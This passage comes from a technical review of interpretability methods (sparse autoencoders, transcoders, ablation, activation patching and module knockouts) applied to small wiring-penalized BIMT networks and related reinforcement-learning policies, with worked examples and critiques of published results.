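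Counting features takes more care because the entries of $z$ cannot be negative. A neuron that takes both positive and negative values may need two entries, one for each sign. BIMT's permutation network has such a neuron in its embedding layer, which stores a learned code for each input. The neuron's value is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

In the worked example, the trunk of the shared chain carries $1 + x_1 - x_2$. Once the decoder's constant accounts for the 1, an SAE needs an upward entry for $x_1$ and a downward entry for $x_2$. It would need the same two entries for a neuron that carries a single quantity ranging from −1 to 1. The activations can be identical in the two cases, so no SAE can distinguish them. The auditor has to vary the inputs and see which ones change the neuron's activation.

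Interference between overlapping features also distorts what an SAE recovers. Cui and colleagues derived the best possible SAE, without a sparsity penalty, for features arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons. In one of their examples, where three features point 120 degrees apart in a two-neuron layer, the SAE recovers true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as 0.3, 0 and 0. Their proof guarantees full recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

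### Counting effective features

The auditor chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of entries in it reveals little about the network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight each entry by how much the SAE uses it. If $z_{i,s}$ is the strength of entry $i$ on sample $s$, its share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

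The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four entries have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213 and $F$ is about 3.4. Four equally used entries would give an $F$ of exactly 4. In a layer of four neurons, $\psi$ is 0.84, and each feature could have its own neuron. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ is 1.7, which Bereska and colleagues would count as superposition.

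The first test of the measure $\psi$ used 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The features varied in importance, and the models varied in how rarely the features occurred. Values of $\psi$ computed from SAE activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. A second test used a 64-neuron network that calculated parities, with dictionaries from half to 16 times the layer's width. With an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

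Bereska and colleagues' results on algorithmic tasks are the closest to BIMT's. Their small transformers had about 12 effective features when reversing short sequences and about 10 when sorting them. When they compressed these networks into fewer dimensions, $\psi$ rose no higher than about 1, and further compression ruined performance. They suspect this is because these tasks use most of their features on every input. In a network learning addition modulo 53, the number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. BIMT's modular-addition network might therefore contain little superposition, although nobody has measured it.

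Applying $\psi$ to a locality-regularized network requires two adjustments. First, $N$ should be the number of live neurons. If an SAE finds 18 effective features in a layer where nine of 32 neurons are live, dividing by the full width gives a reassuring 0.56, while dividing by the number of live neurons gives 2. Second, the measurement should account for the lack of a constant in the decoder of Bereska and colleagues' SAEs, which makes a neuron that swings evenly between positive and negative count as two features. This double counting alone could produce the value of 2 in the example. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $\psi$ to compare networks measured with identical settings rather than reading it as a literal count.

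### How close random dictionaries come

All of this assumes that the SAE has found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested that assumption on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

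When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active entries across a batch, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but found only the common features. TopK recovered 43% of all features, and the other types recovered 7–9%.

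For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. One baseline froze the decoder's directions. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. A third froze the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each entry activates. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries at layer 12. Probing measures how well one or five entries predict a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing entries can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts.

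| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The nearly frozen SAE also scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE's 0.90 on a test of whether a language model could describe each SAE's entries.

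Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one entry and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. No single baseline is close on every measure. But the gaps are small enough that a good score does not establish that an SAE has found real features. An auditor should therefore report how much better the trained SAE scores than a frozen one on the same layer.

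Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote a description of each sampled entry, then used it to pick out the words that activated the entry. Scores on this task were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. In a control where every word received fresh noise as its input, scores fell to near chance.

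Random networks can score well because their inputs already have structure. Any particular word is rare, and random weights can preserve that rarity, so an SAE finds entries that respond to one word each. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activated an entry, they found that entries became less tied to single words in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. They first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the newer title they fault the metrics, which fits their statement that they do not claim SAEs miss what training adds.

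For BIMT networks, the same randomization would be a poor control because it replaces a few large weights with a dense block of medium-sized ones. Shuffling the existing weights within each layer would keep the sparsity but destroy what the network learned.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that a dictionary entry can match the direction of a known true feature yet have no causal effect. It examined features that matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, up to 77% of these matches were causally inert because the encoder never activated the matching entry when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 9% were inert.

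A high count of SAE entries that affect the output may mean only that the SAE is not sparse. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found 328 such entries in a trained SAE, 225 after replacing the decoder with random directions, and 3,040 after replacing the encoder with a random one. The random encoder activated nearly every entry, so many more of them had some effect.

### Narrow layers and small datasets

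Korznikov and colleagues argue that their nearly frozen dictionary cannot have found the model's features by luck. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. In a narrow layer, however, a dictionary can easily match a feature by luck. With six live neurons, a random direction has about a 1.5% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature. A dictionary 32 times the width of the layer has 192 directions, so a completely random one would contain a match about 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, it would still contain one about 42% of the time.

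The usual argument for superposition also fails at this size. In a wide layer, a network can fit many features with little interference because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues express this as a bound on the overlap needed to fit $h$ directions into $d$ dimensions:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{20\ln h}{d}}$$

For 12 features in six neurons, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.9 on overlap, which guarantees nothing because overlap can never exceed 1. The Welch bound implies that some pair among the 12 must overlap by at least 0.30. A small layer can still use superposition, but the interference should be large enough to see directly by activating two features together.

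An SAE can also fail by memorizing a small dataset. Addition modulo 59 has only $59 \times 59 = 3{,}481$ input pairs. For a layer of 100 neurons, a dictionary 35 times as wide would have 3,500 entries, enough to give each pair its own. It could then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, but it would be a lookup table and would not show how the network adds. Training the SAE on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest would reveal the memorization.

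An auditor cannot make such a check on the embedding layer. BIMT's modular-addition network stores each number from 0 to 58 as a vector of 32 values, so the layer consists of 59 vectors. A dictionary only twice as wide as the layer has 64 entries, more than one per number. Its encoder and decoder use 4,096 weights to reproduce 1,888 values. Holding out some of the numbers would not help much, because the SAE can't be expected to reconstruct a vector unlike any it was trained on. The formula tasks avoid this problem because an auditor can draw as many new inputs as needed.

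### Features that curve

The embeddings of two of the network's modules form circles, which can lead even an SAE with a sensible loss to memorize. Suppose the 59 codes lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two neurons. Four dictionary entries, one in each direction along each neuron's axis, reconstruct every code exactly. Their total strength at angle $\theta$ is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. A lookup table of 59 entries, one per number, also reconstructs every code exactly, but its total strength is always 1. This makes the L1 penalty 21% lower, so training favours the lookup table.

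The resulting entries would have excellent labels, such as "the input is 17", but would not show the circle. The effective-feature count would be 59 and $\psi$ would be 29.5, even though the two neurons represent a single angle. An untrained embedding could give much the same result, because 59 random vectors can also have one entry each.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this effect on a plain circle. As an SAE with an L1 penalty was enlarged, its loss kept falling until dozens of entries covered the circle in short arcs. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early. This is probably because an entry needs a precise threshold to respond to one short arc, and a threshold that works at one distance fails at another. If BIMT's codes keep to a thin ring,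 an SAE would split them into short arcs as it did the plain circle.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tested SAEs on artificial circles modelled on modular addition. An SAE with two dictionary entries used both on every input. With ten entries, the directions spread around the circle and only some were active at a time, but there was no natural choice of where they should point. When the data contained two circles, the entries formed two clusters, one for each plane, so the cluster was the meaningful unit.

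*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to answer some criticism of SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a curved feature can have many equally good sets of entries, so two training runs may disagree about individual entries and still represent the same shape. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this with its finding that entries that fail to reappear with a new random seed together span subspaces that do reappear. On artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues could recover the groups by looking at which entries tended to be active together or to exclude one another. They consider this approach less reliable on real networks, where one entry may respond to parts of several shapes.

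Grouping might recover BIMT's circles. It would be harder to apply to the third module, whose codes form a bow tie in three dimensions, and to the in-context regression transformer, where pairs of neurons encode the slope nonlinearly. An SAE can reconstruct such activations accurately even if no entry's strength is proportional to the slope.

### When to read the neurons directly

When there are ten or fewer live neurons, plotting each neuron against every input, or a large sample of inputs, is simpler than training an SAE and depends less on chance. BIMT's permutation network has nine live embedding neurons and 24 possible permutations, so a table of 216 numbers records every activation. Liu and colleagues used these activations to identify the neuron that separates even from odd permutations and to match the others to subgroups and cosets. In the network for three formulas with shared squared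 terms, one layer has three live neurons, which correspond to $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$. In the network for the nested formula, the only live neuron in one layer closely tracks the inner expression.

To test a single neuron in a modular addition network, an auditor can record its response to all 59 numbers and split that response into waves of different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron in an ordinary two-layer network carries a single frequency, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a score for how concentrated each neuron's frequencies are. Neither network had a wiring-length penalty, but the method would work unchanged on BIMT networks. The auditor would still have to explain how the neurons combine, since the calculation depends on many neurons with different frequencies.

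The main weakness of reading neurons one at a time is that it can miss information that several neurons encode jointly. Nine neurons form 36 pairs, which a person can plot in an afternoon. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, and at that size an SAE starts to be worth using if the inputs greatly outnumber the dictionary entries and most features are absent on most inputs. Among BIMT's published networks, the digit classifiers come closest to meeting these conditions.

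### When a transcoder is the better tool

An SAE describes what a layer contains, and an auditor often wants to know what the layer does. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$ under a sparsity constraint. Each entry now has encoder weights that read from the input and decoder weights that write to the output, so it describes a step of computation.

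If a block computes several logical ANDs on shared hidden neurons, an SAE trained on its output might list the ANDs correctly without showing how the block computed them. A transcoder could give each AND its own entry, such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and the auditor could check whether the retained connections provide a path from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to that output. If a block only passes features along, as the trunk of the shared chain does, the transcoder's entries should copy inputs to outputs.

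*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that transcoders are better, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, so it is unknown how far they would outperform frozen versions of themselves. A transcoder also learns only to reproduce the output, so it may compute that output differently from the network. Comparing the transcoder with known neurons tests whether it does. In a block with few live neurons, each with one function, the best transcoder may just duplicate those neurons. Transcoders are most useful where the hidden neurons are polysemantic and too numerous to plot.

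## Ablation and patching as tests of what the connections do

An SAE or a transcoder can describe a layer in detail without showing which parts of it the output depends on. To find out, an auditor has to change part of the network and measure the effect. In a locality-regularized network, the obvious parts to change are the live neurons, the retained connections and the visible modules. Researchers have run such experiments on BIMT networks and on a closely related type of network, but nearly always by changing one part at a time.

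### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation copies it from a run on another input. The shared chain from the earlier worked example shows how much the choice matters. Its trunk carries $s = 1 + x_1 - x_2$, and its outputs are $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(1-s)$. Suppose the input is $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0$, and the resampled value comes from an input with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.3$:

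| Replacement | Trunk value | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Zero-ablating this trunk pushes the second output to 1, as if $x_2$ were fully on, because the trunk's resting value is 1, not 0.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ordinary networks on addition modulo 31. In some, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added the same constant to all the logits, the raw scores a network gives to the possible answers. These neurons looked important under zero ablation, but replacing each one's activation with its mean changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

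Mean ablation can set activations to values that no input produces. In two modules of BIMT's addition network, the codes for the numbers 0 to 58 form a circle, so their mean lies near the centre, where there is no number. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and means both take a network too far from activations that can actually occur. Resampling a single neuron avoids this by using its value from another input, but combining that value with the other neurons' original values may still create a state that no input produces.

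Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend copying activations from a run on a chosen input, because the auditor can then decide which difference to trace. Suppose both features start at zero. Patching in the trunk's value from a run where only $x_1$ differs changes only the first output, and patching in its value from a run where only $x_2$ differs changes only the second. These patches show that the trunk carries both features, which zero ablation alone could not show.

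### Removing a weight instead of a neuron

Zeroing a neuron cuts all its outgoing connections at once, while deleting one weight tests a single connection. In the formula Liu and colleagues wrote out for their crescent classifier, one neuron's activation, $\sigma(1.44x_2 + 1.43)$, enters both the final score, with a weight of 5.16, and the input of another neuron, with a weight of −0.86. Ablating the neuron removes both uses, so testing each one separately requires deleting individual weights.

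Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, which lets a changed activation reach only one later component. In a fully connected network without skip connections, editing a single weight does this, because the weight is the only direct link between its two neurons.

The choice of replacement value matters here too. Deleting the weight $w$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ removes the signal $w h_i$, including its constant part. To remove only the part that varies with the input, the auditor can set $w$ to zero and add the average signal to the receiving neuron's bias:

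$$b_j \;\rightarrow\; b_j + w\,\bar{h}_i$$

Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights in their crescent classifier without this correction. The neuron above has an activation of 1.15 even when $x_2 = 0$, so deleting the −0.86 weight moves the next neuron's input by about 1 at that point. Some of the damage they observed may therefore come from removing a constant offset.

### Why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests

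Patching uses a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted input, which does not. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary, since the behaviour breaks if it is. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these operations noising and denoising, and stress that they can give different results.

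Suppose an output needs both neuron A and neuron B, as in a logical AND. Noising either neuron breaks the output, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one neuron doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising identifies neither. If either neuron is enough, as in a logical OR, the results reverse. Denoising either neuron restores the output, but noising only one has no effect, because the other still works.

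Sufficiency is also easy to show at a bottleneck. In BIMT's network for the nested formula, one layer has a single live neuron, so copying in that neuron's clean activation restores almost all of the output, whatever the earlier layers do. This confirms that the signal passes through the neuron, which the diagram already shows.

In language models, redundancy can be hard to detect because a backup component becomes active only after the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that contributes 1 unit to the output would appear to contribute only 0.3 under ablation. Backups may be rarer in locality-regularized networks, since an inactive backup adds to the wiring penalty without reducing the error, but nobody has checked.

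### Interaction scores

Testing groups of parts reveals both redundancy and joint computation. Let $E(S)$ be the loss of performance after removing the set of parts $S$. The interaction score for two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

In the following cases, the performance measure is an output that should be 5 in the row where the parts contribute separately and 1 in the other two rows.

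| Arrangement | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 3, B adds 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive score indicates redundancy. A negative score means that the damage from removing A overlaps with the damage from removing B. This can happen because the parts combine their signals, or because A feeds B, so removing either one breaks the same chain. The diagram can help distinguish these cases because it shows whether A's retained connections lead to B.

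The score also depends on the performance measure. Suppose parts A and B each add 3 to the gap between the right answer's logit and that of the only alternative. The gap is 6 with both present, 3 with one and 0 with neither, so the interaction measured in logits is exactly zero. But removing one part leaves accuracy at 100%, while removing both lowers it to 50%, so the accuracy score is +0.5 and the parts look redundant. If a fixed bias of 4 favours the wrong answer, the gaps become 2, −1 and −4. Removing either part now makes every answer wrong, so the accuracy score is −1 and the parts seem to need each other, although the interaction in logits is still zero. This is one reason to follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to measure logit differences, which capture partial contributions that accuracy misses.

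BIMT networks are small enough for more thorough tests than researchers can run on language models. The crescent classifier has six useful hidden neurons, so an auditor could test all 64 on-off combinations. The permutation network has nine live embedding neurons, which make 512. The digit classifier is too large to test every combination. Liu and colleagues count 38 strong features in its first layer, which form 703 pairs but about 275 billion combinations, so an auditor would have to test pairs or whole modules.

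Ablating neurons in pairs would not be enough for the in-context regression transformer, where neurons 8 and 9 together encode the slope, as do neurons 11 and 19. If the two pairs are redundant, removing neurons 8 and 9 would leave a usable copy of the slope in neurons 11 and 19. Testing all 16 combinations of ablated and intact neurons among these four would show whether the pairs are redundant.

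### Rereading the modular-addition knockouts

BIMT's modular-addition network has 100% accuracy with all three modules, but only 15.25% without module A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. These figures are enough to test Liu and colleagues' comparison with majority voting.

Suppose each module casts one vote for an answer, and let $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ be the shares of inputs on which each module votes wrongly. For a majority of three to be right every time, at most one module can be wrong on any input, so $e_A + e_B + e_C \le 1$. After A is gone, B and C still agree on the right answer for at least $1 - e_B - e_C$ of the inputs. Adding up the accuracies from the three knockouts gives

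$$\text{total} \;\ge\; 3 - 2(e_A + e_B + e_C) \;\ge\; 1$$

The average accuracy after a knockout would therefore be at least 33.3%, even if every tie went to the wrong answer, and at least 66.7% if a coin toss broke the ties. The measured average is 26.1%, so the modules cannot literally be voting. Giving them unequal weights doesn't change this conclusion, because either any two can still outvote the third, or one module decides alone and removing another doesn't lower accuracy.

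Liu and colleagues also note that networks trained from other random seeds usually have an odd number of modules, which a voting system might need to avoid ties. This is at most suggestive evidence of voting, because it comes from counting modules in drawings, and the knockout figures are much more direct.

A looser kind of voting fits better, in which each module adds a score to all 59 answers and the highest total wins. In ordinary networks that learn modular addition, the logit for answer $c$ is roughly

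$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

where each $k$ is a frequency the network uses. The right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency, but its lead over the runner-up depends on how many frequencies there are. For an idealized calculation, take 17, 3 and 44, the frequencies that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found in a network trained without a wiring penalty. With all three, the right answer leads by 1.06. With any two, the lead is 0.14 or 0.34, and with one it is 0.006. A network that computes these scores with errors of a few tenths could be nearly perfect with three modules and wrong on many inputs with two. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses "majority voting" in this looser sense, for the way noise cancels when many neurons add up their signals. Module C may not fit the formula, however, since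 its codes form a bow tie rather than a circle.

Alternatively, the answer may be available only from the modules' combined outputs. Suppose a network adds numbers modulo 60, with one module computing the sum's remainder after division by 3, another by 4 and another by 5. No single remainder determines the answer, but only one number from 0 to 59 fits all three. Removing a module would leave three, four or five candidates, for accuracies of 33%, 25% or 20%. These are close to the BIMT figures, although the modulus there is 59, which is prime and cannot be split this way exactly. The BIMT modules could still do something similar if each gave a rough position for the answer.

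The published knockouts cannot distinguish these two accounts, and under both of them no single module reliably contains the sum. Running each module alone would help if the auditor records the rank of the right answer as well as the accuracy. A module that adds a weak but complete signal should rank the right answer at or near the top, while one that computes something like a remainder should give the same score to a whole group of answers. If noise has blurred the circles enough, the two will still be hard to tell apart.

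Interaction scores provide evidence against redundancy without further experiments. The accuracy losses from knocking out A and B separately add up to 155.4 percentage points, but knocking out both together can reduce accuracy by at most 100, so their interaction score is −55.4 or lower. The corresponding upper limits are −51.1 for A and C and −37.0 for B and C. To learn whether the modules combine their signals before the output, an auditor would need to run the double knockouts and measure the effects as logit differences against a fixed wrong answer. If the modules' signals combine only when the output layer adds up their scores, the interactions measured this way should be zero.

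Zhong and colleagues ran similar experiments on a network with no wiring penalty and no working attention. Accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle of the embedding and 91.4% when they kept three. The errors with one circle were concentrated at particular values of $a - b$, and other circles compensated for them. Plotting the BIMT network's errors after each knockout against $a - b$ would show whether its modules also compensate for each other's errors.

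Sager and colleagues removed input frequencies and found a more gradual decline. Test accuracy was 83% without the two strongest frequencies and 44% without the four strongest. The drop in accuracy more than tripled when the number of removed frequencies doubled, which suggests some redundancy when many are available. Removing two or four frequencies at random left 94% and 83%. The BIMT knockouts have no random control. Since most neurons in a BIMT network are idle, a fair control would remove random groups of active neurons with the same total weight as the module.

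### Circuits in BIMT digit classifiers

Nainani (2024) applied patching to BIMT more systematically in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He trained handwritten-digit classifiers under five regimes: no penalty, L1, L1 with distance weighting, L1 with swaps, and full BIMT. He then looked for the neurons that detect closed circles and those that detect straight lines.

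For circles, the clean image was an 8 and the corrupted image a 3, or a 6 and a 5. The digits in each pair have similar shapes, but only the clean one contains a closed loop. For lines, one pair was a clean 4 and a corrupted 9. Nainani copied one clean activation at a time into the corrupted run and measured how far the logits still were from those of the clean run:

$$\|L_{\text{corrupted}} - L_{\text{clean}}\|_2$$

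The circuit consisted of the neurons in each layer that made this distance smallest. He calls the method recursive activation patching, named after the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which starts at the output and works backward through the connections that matter. Finally, he compared the circuit's logits with those of the full network. In the table, a smaller distance means a closer match, and sparsity runs from 0 to 1.

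| Training | Circles: distance | Circles: sparsity | Lines: distance | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 |

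BIMT has the best average in every column, and Nainani concludes that it outperforms the other regimes. Its advantage over the unpenalized network is large, but plain L1 achieves 86% of that advantage on circles and 99% on lines. On lines, the difference between BIMT and L1 is far smaller than the error margins. On circles, the difference is clearer in logits, but the circuits had similar accuracies on the 3s and 8s (97.04% for BIMT and 96.08% for L1). Finding the circle circuit took 93.8 seconds for BIMT and 95.4 for the unpenalized network, a difference of less than 2%.

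The error margins also leave out variation between training runs. Nainani trained one network per regime and repeated the evaluation on 50 samples of 500 images, so the intervals show only how the results vary with the images. Tiny changes to the starting weights altered the wiring of BIMT's addition network, so the ranking of the regimes could change with a new seed.

The sparsity columns are also weak evidence, because a circuit taken from a sparse network will be sparse, as Nainani acknowledges. The unpenalized network has the same sparsity, 0.864, on both tasks, which suggests that the number depends mostly on how many neurons the method keeps. A better comparison would count the connections each network needs to match its own outputs equally well.

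The distances have a similar problem. Nainani measures them in raw logits, so a network with smaller outputs gets a smaller distance for the same relative error. Liu and colleagues trained their digit classifiers with a squared-error loss, presumably toward 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest. The targets for two different digits would then be 1.41 apart, so if Nainani's networks used the same targets, even BIMT's distance of 1.27 would be a sizeable error. Dividing each distance by the typical size of the network's logits would make the regimes easier to compare.

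It is also unclear whether the circuits detect circles, because patching from an 8 to a 3 finds neurons that respond to any difference between those digits, including strokes on the left side. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for evidence of a circuit: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Nainani's experiments cover the restoring step and part of the replacement step. Ablating the circuit and testing the network on 0s and 9s, which also contain loops, would address the rest. Because he scored neurons one at a time by denoising, the search could miss a neuron that helps only when another is restored with it. A circuit can also match the full network's outputs without working the same way, a problem shared by pruned circuits in weight-sparse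 transformers.

Nainani names polysemantic neurons as the biggest threat to his conclusions. Training for modularity might make a network so sparse that all its remaining neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The circuits would then be small but would not break down into interpretable parts. His experiments did not test for this, and a low logit distance does not rule it out.

### Modules in reinforcement-learning policies

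In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) disabled whole modules in networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents moved through small grids. Some had to reach a goal in a two- or three-dimensional grid while avoiding moving obstacles, and others had to reach the correct one of two keys. Each policy, the network that chooses the actions, had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

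They used a variant of the wiring-length penalty that takes a logarithm:

$$\lambda \sum \log\bigl((d - d_s)\,|w| + 1\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a connection, between 1 and about 1.41, and $d_s = 0.95$. Subtracting $d_s$ magnifies the effect of small differences in length. For a small weight, the penalty on the longest connection is about nine times the penalty on a vertical one, although the longest connection is only 41% longer. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many medium ones. For example, if $d - d_s$ were 1, the penalty would be 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2, while the L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

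The agents also swapped neuron positions during training, as in BIMT. After the main phase, Soligo and colleagues set every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer to zero and continued training without the penalty. The final diagrams therefore show every remaining weight, which removes one of the main doubts about BIMT's drawings. At the point where modules first appeared, the method had reduced success by 11 to 13% in the obstacle tasks and by under 1% in the key task. Under stronger penalties, the obstacle networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, so they were tidier partly because they ignored part of the task.

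To find modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues grouped the neurons twice with the Louvain algorithm, a standard graph-clustering method, once using the weights and once using correlations between activations. They then merged neighbouring weight-based modules whenever this raised the sum of two scores, one for how isolated the modules were and one for how well the two groupings agreed. At the strongest penalty, merging raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the final agreement therefore comes from a procedure that selects for it.

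The interventions changed weights rather than activations. In negative saturation, Soligo and colleagues replaced all of a module's parameters with −50 to disable it, then recorded the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. The results for one three-dimensional policy were:

| Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Forward/back moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 42.6% | 36.1% | 0.77 |
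| Forward/back | 40.7% | 52.9% | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| Left/right | 22.6% | 6.2% | 71.2% | 0.45 |
| Up/down | 6.0% | 22.9% | 71.1% | 0.53 |

Disabling a module mostly removed moves along one axis, as expected from the diagram. But this test is easier to pass than it looks, because the modules include the connections into the action outputs. Values of −50 can therefore lower those actions' scores regardless of what the rest of the module computes. The result confirms which actions a module controls, but is weaker evidence of how it computes the choice between them.

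Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules kept working, because the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise. But that share can fall just because episodes last longer. With the forward/back module disabled, left/right moves went from 2.6 successes per failure to about 0.5. This doesn't prove that the left/right module was damaged, since an agent that can barely move forward or back often cannot reach its goal. Testing only episodes in which the goal lies along the intact axes would show whether the module itself was damaged.

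Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module reveals more about its function. In a strongly penalized key-task policy, up/down moves originally led to 37 successes per failure. Saturating the up/down module reduced this ratio to 9. Reversing the module produced 103 failures per success, and 98.6% of the agent's moves were up or down. The module therefore affects both how often the agent moves along that axis and which way it goes.

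The modules were less separate in a key-task policy with a weaker penalty. Saturating its left/right module reduced left/right moves only from 49.9% to 28.0%, but success fell from 0.99 to 0.16. In the strongly penalized policy, success was 0.39 after the equivalent intervention. Each result comes from a single example network. Soligo and colleagues did not disable modules in pairs or compare them with random groups of weights, so the size of any interaction is unknown. They suggest that changing activations may work better than changing parameters in more complex networks, where modules will be less independent.

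The diagram of a policy trained to play Pong showed a strong connection from the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position is a usable but fragile clue to where the ball is. Policies retrained without this input could still win every game, so the task does not require it, but the original policy may still have depended on it. Resampling the opponent's position in the original policy's input, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, would measure that dependence directly.

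## Probing and neuron selectivity in spatially penalized networks

Patching can show that an output depends on a neuron without showing what the neuron's activity stands for. To find out, an auditor can choose a variable, such as the slope in BIMT's in-context regression task, and train a probe to predict it from the activations. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{v} = a^\top h + b$$

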